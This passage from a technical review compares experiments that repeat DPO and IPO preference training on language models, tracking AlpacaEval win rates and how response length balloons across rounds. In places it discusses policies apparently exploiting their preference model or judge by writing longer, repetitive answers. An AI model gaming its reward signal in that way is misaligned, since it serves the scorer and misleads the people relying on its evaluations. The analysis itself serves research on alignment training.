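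In the text of their paper, Wu and colleagues report an IPO win rate of 25.45% and a length of 2,654 characters, but neither number is in their table. The highest IPO win rate in the table is 23.78%, and the nearest length is 2,660. The text may describe an earlier run whose figures they later replaced, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on small differences between the IPO rows.

### Attempts at replication

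The AlpacaEval figures for DPO and IPO in *S-SPPO* are almost certainly copied from Wu and colleagues, so they add no evidence about either method. Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that they implemented iterative DPO and IPO themselves, with the same pipeline as SPPO. But all 18 figures match Wu and colleagues' to the last digit, and new runs would involve new random samples at every stage.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues generated new answers from the released SPPO models and scored them with another version of the GPT-4 Turbo judge, which provides a partial check on SPPO. The length-controlled win rate again rose every round, from 28.80% to 32.60% and then 34.90%. The new answers were 6% to 9% longer than those Wu and colleagues had measured from the same models. The 8% growth in DPO's answer length in the third round is no larger than this discrepancy, but IPO's 57% increase is much larger.

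The nearest independent comparison is by Le, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *iREPO*. After supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, they trained Mistral 7B and Phi-2, a smaller Microsoft model, for three rounds with each of DPO, IPO and their own method. Each round used a fresh sample of UltraFeedback prompts, 15,000 for Mistral and 20,000 for Phi-2. The table gives averages over the same six kinds of benchmark as the Open LLM Leaderboard.

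| Model and loss | After supervised fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 59.01% | 63.51% | 63.53% | 63.54% |
| Mistral 7B, IPO | 59.01% | 62.67% | 62.99% | 63.09% |
| Phi-2, DPO | 61.10% | 62.53% | 62.24% | 62.10% |
| Phi-2, IPO | 61.10% | 62.59% | 62.96% | 62.98% |

Here IPO improved slightly in every round on both models, so repeated IPO does not always lead to the second-round drop seen earlier. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the gain came in the first round.

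Le and colleagues report that DPO beat IPO on MT-Bench, with win rates of 54.97% for DPO and 32.05% for IPO on Mistral, and 51.57% and 45.94% on Phi-2. These percentages match the published counts only if half of the losses, rather than half of the ties, are added to the wins, so either the column headings are swapped or the percentages are wrong. If ties count as half a win, the listed counts give 45% for DPO and 37% for IPO on Mistral, and 24% and 23% on Phi-2. DPO leads either way, but its lead on Phi-2 may be negligible.

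This experiment does not test Wu and colleagues' account of length. Le and colleagues report no response lengths. They describe generating new responses only for their own method, so their DPO and IPO models probably trained on the dataset's stored pairs in every round. If so, a bias in the labeller could not compound from round to round.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate also fell in the third round for two other iterated methods, and suggests that new prompts in each round might help. Wu and colleagues used new prompts in each round, so reused prompts cannot explain the falls in their DPO and IPO runs.

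## Repeated DPO in other experiments, with and without a length correction

In Wu and colleagues' *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), DPO's length-controlled win rate peaked in the second round and then fell. Most other experiments with repeated DPO showed no such fall on AlpacaEval 2. But in every experiment that repeated DPO without a length correction and measured length, answers were longer at the end than at the start, in one case more than five times as long.

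### Direct Nash Optimization on Mistral and Llama

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method for repeated training that defines a response's reward as its chance of beating the current policy's responses. They ran the experiments in 2024.

The exact version of DNO trains βm, the margin times β, towards the difference between two responses' rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the target margin is at most 1/β, twice IPO's target. The practical version, which Tsai and colleagues tested, drops this target and applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs with clearly different ratings. It also updates the reference model every round, so it is a form of repeated DPO.

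Each round uses a different third of UltraFeedback's prompts. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o then rates all six from 0 to 6. Any response rated 5 or 6 is paired, as the chosen response, with responses rated at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough if the policy's response beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own writing highly. Each round also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds.

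The table shows length-controlled and raw win rates against GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 (a 2023 version of GPT-4). GPT-4o judged every comparison. Offline DPO means three epochs of training on UltraFeedback's stored pairs.

| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, start | 6.8%, 5.5% | 18.4%, 18.7% | 1,375 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1%, 5.9% | 23.3%, 24.6% | 1,465 |
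| DNO, round 1 | 9.9%, 10.6% | 33.6%, 35.1% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 13.6%, 13.5% | 38.7%, 40.2% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.4%, 18.5% | 38.2%, 37.9% | 7,506 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.7%, 35.5% | 49.6%, 62.2% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0%, 37.6% | 66.4%, 54.1% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0%, 43.0% | 61.4%, 68.5% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6%, 44.7% | 64.9%, 71.4% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3%, 48.3% | 70.2%, 74.6% | 3,786 |

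Llama's win rates rose every round against both GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613. Mistral's rose every round against GPT-4o, but against GPT-4-0613 they fell after the second round, by 0.5 points with length control and 2.3 points without. A raw win rate in this study has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The comparison with offline DPO overstates the benefit of repetition, because DNO also learned from GPT-4o's responses. In a separate Llama run without those responses, three rounds reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.0% against GPT-4o, the same as offline DPO. The raw win rate was 40.9%, 3.3 points higher than offline DPO's. The two runs used different data and different amounts of training, so this comparison is only approximate.

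GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, and model judges tend to favour writing like their own. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses instead, the 8B model gained 8.4 length-controlled points against GPT-4o, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o rated them. Nearly all of the 8.4-point gain came in the first two rounds.

### Where Mistral's extra length came from

In the first round, GPT-4o's responses to the training prompts were longer than Mistral's (1,148 characters against 806). Two-thirds of the pairs trained Mistral to prefer a GPT-4o response to one of its own, which probably explains some of the early growth. From the second round on, Mistral's responses were longer than GPT-4o's, and they kept growing. Llama's responses were longer than GPT-4o's from the start, but its answers still grew by 69%.

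Imitating a wordy teacher therefore cannot be the main cause. By the third round, the chosen response came from the policy itself in 77% of Mistral's pairs and 72% of Llama's, and the rating step did not control for length. Tsai and colleagues give average lengths for GPT-4o's responses and the policy's, but not for chosen and rejected ones, so their figures cannot show how strongly the ratings favoured long responses.

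A small number of very long answers also raises the averages. Llama's third-round answers have a mean length of 3,786 characters but a median of 2,796, and about 5% of them reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit.

Mistral's answers grew less when it first had supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best responses, staying between 1,768 and 2,078 characters over three rounds of DNO. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o still rose every round, from 10.2% to 11.4% to 12.6%, though it ended about six points lower than it did without the fine-tuning.

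### Length-controlled win rates for very long answers

The length correction lowered Mistral's third-round score only from 18.5% to 18.4%, even though its answers are about four times as long as GPT-4o's on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. In another Llama run, where answers averaged 5,324 characters, the correction raised the win rate from 41.8% to 43.9%.

A length correction can raise a wordy model's score if the regression attributes some of the model's losses to its extra length. The same mechanism raised the score of Dubois and colleagues' truncated GPT-4 answers, except that the regression attributed those losses to shortness. When nearly all of a model's answers are far longer than the opponent's, the regression is also fitted on few comparisons at similar lengths. Tsai and colleagues did not validate the correction for answers this long. Their length-controlled gains on Mistral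 are therefore weak evidence that the answers would win at normal length, and do not show that a user would want 7,500 characters.

### Label noise and a merged reference model

Wrong labels can produce a late fall in win rate. In Fu and Xue's DPO run on Llama 3.2 3B with 10% of the labels reversed, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's answers dropped from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. The next table gives their raw win rates against the starting model for different shares of reversed labels, with their own method, TPMM-DPO, in the last column.

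| Labels reversed | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With no labels reversed, DPO's win rate rose in all three rounds, though by less each time. With 10% or 30% reversed, it peaked in the second round. With 50% reversed, the labels carry no information, and the win rate stayed near 50%.

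UltraRM-13B, the reward model that labelled the pairs before the reversals, also scored the third-round answers lower than the second-round ones in the 10% run. By contrast, PairRM rated each round above the last in Wu and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-4's verdicts became less favourable. The decline in Fu and Xue's experiment therefore looks like damage from wrong labels, whereas the one in Wu and colleagues' could come from a policy exploiting its preference model. Fu and Xue report no response lengths, so how much length contributed to their result is unknown.

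TPMM-DPO replaces the refreshed reference model with a blend of every model so far. If θ₀ stands for the starting model's parameters and θ₁ to θ_T for those of the later policies, the blend is

θ* = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Tθ_T

The shares α are positive and add up to 1. For example, with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a parameter with the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 in three models becomes 1.11. To find the shares, Fu and Xue freeze all the models and minimise

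−log σ(β(s_w − s_l)) − λH(α)

Here s_w and s_l are the blended model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and H(α) = −Σ α log α is the entropy of the shares. The entropy is zero when one model has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal, so a larger λ spreads the shares more evenly. The blend is used only as the reference model for the next round, and the final model is the policy from the last round.

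With λ = 0.1, TPMM-DPO's length-controlled win rate reached 38.8% in the third round, compared with 31.6% for a blend with equal shares and 23.4% for ordinary repeated DPO. Fu and Xue appear to have chosen λ using the same win rates they report, which probably makes the learned shares look better than they are. The benefit of keeping older models in the reference is more credible, because equal shares need no tuning and still beat ordinary repeated DPO. It also fits the theory that a partly refreshed reference limits how far the model can drift over repeated rounds.

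### A length penalty from the second round on

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added R-DPO's length penalty to repeated DPO to control response length, a combination called iLR-DPO. The starting model was OpenChat 3.5, a chat model based on Mistral 7B. The first round used existing responses from the Nectar dataset. In later rounds, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, picked the better one.

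The researchers searched three values of β in every round but used a single length penalty, 0.02 per token. They saw no need to keep answers shorter than about 2,000 characters, the average for the top models on AlpacaEval, so they applied no penalty in the first round. The final model's answers average 2,045 characters, almost the same as the baseline's 2,049.

| Training | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
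|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | about 2,060 | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds of DPO | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds of iLR-DPO | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The paper's text gives plain repeated DPO a length-controlled win rate of 12%, which would mean its performance collapsed, but the results table gives 45.5%, with a raw win rate of 57.6%. The 12 is almost certainly the difference between these two rates in percentage points. If so, the length penalty raised the length-controlled rate by 5 points, and plain DPO also gained a good deal from the extra rounds.

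Plain repeated DPO looks worse on Arena-Hard, where it scored 4 points lower after three rounds than after one. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, so a judge that simply preferred long answers would have raised the score. Two published samples suggest why the score fell. One, on why the moon is visible by day, gives the same causes three times under new headings. The other, on teaching a cat French, runs on until it hits the token limit.

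Even with the length penalty, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 73.7% after the first round of iLR-DPO to 65.8% after the third, and one round of DPO still had the highest Arena-Hard score. Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs brought no significant gain, so the extra rounds did need fresh responses.

### AIPO and the similarity of self-generated pairs

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, investigated the DPO loss itself as a possible cause of growing response length. In their paper, "IPO" means iterative preference optimisation, their name for repeated rounds of training, and is unrelated to the identity preference optimisation loss.

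They first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for one round on UltraFeedback prompts, changing one part of the data at a time. With the dataset's stored responses, answers averaged 1,664 characters under GPT-4's labels and 1,623 under PairRM's. When the model wrote the responses itself and PairRM ranked them, answers grew to 2,198 characters and the length-controlled win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.7%.

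PairRM labelled the data for both the 1,623-character and 2,198-character runs, so its preferences alone cannot explain the difference in length. The self-generated responses might have included more long candidates, but Shen and colleagues do not report the length gap within each set of pairs.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the similarity of self-generated responses is the cause. Chosen and rejected responses had a similarity of 0.86 when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 for the stored ones, where 1 means identical texts. The model also assigned much higher probability to its own responses, with an average log-probability of −0.27 per token, against −1.1 for stored chosen responses and −1.9 for stored rejected ones. They argue that forcing DPO to separate two likely and nearly identical responses exaggerates the gradient.

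That argument is only a hypothesis. At the start of a round, DPO gives every pair the same weight, however similar its responses are. Similarity could still matter because labels for near-identical responses are less reliable, and because length may account for more of the difference between responses that share most of their content.

Their correction uses s_ref, the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. The AIPO loss is

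L = −log σ(βm − αβ · s_ref) − λa_w

The last term, where a_w is the chosen response's average log-probability per token, keeps the chosen response likely. The term with α lowers the weight of pairs in which the reference model assigns the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. Long responses usually have low log-probabilities, so the α term acts partly as a length penalty. In Shen and colleagues' data, s_ref correlated at −0.47 with the length gap.

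The penalty is mild. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one and each token has a log-probability of −0.27, s_ref is about −54. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the added term is 0.27, which lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.43. The iLR-DPO penalty would add 4 for the same pair and lower the weight to 0.02.

The results differ by starting model. AIPO's answers averaged 2,423 characters on Mistral 7B, up from 1,676 before training, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% and a raw rate of 37.8%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct they averaged 1,977 characters, close to the 1,920 that Meng and colleagues measured before training, with a length-controlled rate of 46.2% and a raw rate of 45.3%. Shen and colleagues also found that length was generally less of a problem for stronger starting models under plain repeated DPO. SimPO produced the longest answers of the losses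 they applied repeatedly, so its averaging over tokens does not control length once the model trains on its own responses.

### Length-balanced pairs in DICE

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and choose pairs whose two responses are roughly equal in length. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* did this with DICE, which starts from a model already trained with one round of DPO. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt and scores them by its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. DICE then subtracts a penalty for every character and takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the pair.

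A simple search finds the length penalty at which chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same average length. In the first round on Zephyr 7B, a DPO-trained Mistral model, the search reduced the average gap from 1,031 characters to 21. It needs no training runs because it only changes which existing responses form the pairs. DICE also draws half of its training pairs from the original dataset to limit the damage from errors in the implicit reward.

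| Penalty per character | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.023, from the search | 1,848 | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| 0.046 | 1,185 | 14.9% | 10.8% |

These are first-round results on Zephyr, which started at 12.7% length-controlled and 10.7% raw. Compared with training on unbalanced pairs, balancing them raised the length-controlled rate by 3.1 points and lowered the raw rate by 1.4. Doubling the penalty used to balance the pairs lowered both rates. When the DICE researchers instead applied R-DPO's penalty to unbalanced pairs, the length-controlled rate was 16.3% with answers of 2,629 characters, or 16.0% with answers of 2,030 characters at a larger penalty. Selecting pairs was better on this data, though they tried only two values of R-DPO's penalty.

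A second round of DICE raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate to 20.7%. On a Llama 3 8B model, two rounds raised it from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. Llama's raw win rate rose more, from 15.5% to 31.0%. It ended higher than the length-controlled rate, which suggests that Llama's answers became longer than the baseline's even with balanced pairs. The researchers saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

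In two of their comparison runs on Zephyr, the length-controlled win rate did fall in the second round. A second round on the same stored pairs cut it from 13.4% to 5.0%, well below the starting model's. When Zephyr graded its own responses using a written prompt, the length-controlled rate fell from 15.4% to 14.1%, while the raw rate stayed at about 17.8%. Neither fall occurred on Llama.

### Self-rewarding models

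*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced the idea of a model grading its own responses. After supervised training, Llama 2 70B went through two rounds of DPO on responses it had written and scored itself. Its raw win rate doubled, from 9.9% to 20.4%, while its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. The experiment came before AlpacaEval's length correction, so the doubling alone is poor evidence of better answers.

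In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), ordinary self-rewarding first raised a 3B Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 3.0% to 3.9%, but later iterations scored 2.7% and 2.6%. This resembles the rise and fall in Wu and colleagues' runs, but the drop amounts to about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so it could easily be chance.

### Patterns across the runs

The table compares runs from start to finish. A dash marks a missing figure. For the two runs on Llama 3.2 3B, with 10% of labels reversed, the raw win rate is measured against the starting model.

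| Run | Preference model | Reference model | Rounds | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | Previous policy | 3 | 1,375 → 7,506 | 6.8% → 18.4% | 5.5% → 18.5% |
| DNO, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Previous policy | 3 | 2,237 → 3,786 | 31.7% → 45.3% | 35.5% → 48.3% |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | UltraRM-13B | Previous policy | 3 | – | 28.7% in round 2, then 23.4% | 50.0% → 59.7% |
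| TPMM-DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | UltraRM-13B | Blend of all policies | 3 | – | 38.8% in round 3 | 50.0% → 68.4% |
| DPO, OpenChat 7B | Starling-RM-34B | Previous policy | 3 | 1,376 → about 5,600 | 17.7% → 45.5% | 12.4% → 57.6% |
| iLR-DPO, OpenChat 7B | Starling-RM-34B | Previous policy | 3 | 1,376 → 2,045 | 17.7% → 50.5% | 12.4% → 50.3% |
| AIPO, Mistral 7B | PairRM | Previous policy | Best of several | 1,676 → 2,423 | 17.1% → 29.6% | 14.7% → 37.8% |
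| DICE, Zephyr 7B | Its own implicit reward | Previous policy | 2 | – | 12.7% → 20.7% | 10.7% → 20.2% |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | The policy itself | Previous policy | 2 | 1,092 → 2,552 | – | 9.9% → 20.4% |

Answers grew to between 1.7 and 5.5 times their starting length without a length correction, and to about 1.5 times with one. They grew whether the labels came from GPT-4o, a reward model or the policy itself, so the growth is not due to any single preference model. The two largest increases were in models derived from Mistral 7B, which is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that the starting model matters.

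Only the OpenChat rows compare the same training with and without a length penalty. The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate but lowered the raw one. DICE's first-round test showed the same pattern. In both cases, a developer choosing by raw win rate would have chosen the more verbose version.

DPO's length-controlled win rate falls in only one row, the one with deliberately reversed labels. In another run, from *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), three rounds of DPO raised the rate from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%. Gains often shrink after the first round, but DNO's gains on Mistral grew.

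No run in the table used the original model as a fixed reference throughout. TPMM-DPO comes closest, since its blend always includes the starting model. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the growth in length a fixed reference would prevent.

### Other repeated runs of IPO

Repeated runs of the IPO loss are much rarer. Besides those of Wu and colleagues and Le and colleagues, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) report one in *COMAL*. They trained Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B model after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat. They split UltraFeedback's prompts into six sets of about 10,000 and used one set per round, so six rounds covered every prompt once. In each round, the policy wrote five responses per prompt, a preference model picked the best and worst, and the policy from the previous round served as the reference. They set β to 0.002, which gives a target margin of 250.

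IPO improved faster than the other methods at first, but after the first pass it fell behind them and its answers lengthened rapidly. The same preference model labelled the training pairs and judged the answers, so IPO fell behind even by the standard it was trained on. Length can therefore grow rapidly even when it does not help the policy win under its own preference model. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, PairRM continued to rate IPO's longer answers highly.

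A method that fell behind did not necessarily get worse. IPO's best and last checkpoints have identical win rates against the starting model (67.3%), one round of DPO (62.4%) and one round of IPO (58.8%), so they are probably the same checkpoint.

The same experiment offers some evidence for a partly fixed reference. INPO uses a squared loss like IPO's, but measures the margin against a mixture of the original model, with one-third of the weight, and the current policy, with two-thirds. At the same β, INPO's best checkpoint beat IPO's 55.3% of the time, and INPO's win rate began to fall only after five passes, or 30 rounds. COMAL, proposed by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, replaces the original model in this mixture with the latest policy when progress stalls. It kept improving until the sixth pass and beat IPO's best checkpoint 55.9% of the time. These results come from one small model with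 limited tuning, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

In a separate test with three responses and cyclic preferences, repeated DPO and repeated IPO both kept cycling, as Chen, He and colleagues' analysis predicts. The language-model runs are too short and noisy to show such a cycle.

A fall from one round to the next can also reverse. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* averages three training runs per method. In its results, INPO's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 52.4% in the second round to 50.8% in the third. XPO, a variant of DPO that encourages exploration, did worse on AlpacaEval 2 in the second round but recovered in the third. Wu and colleagues stopped after three rounds, and their DPO run's length-controlled win rate fell only in the third, so their results don't show whether the decline would have continued.
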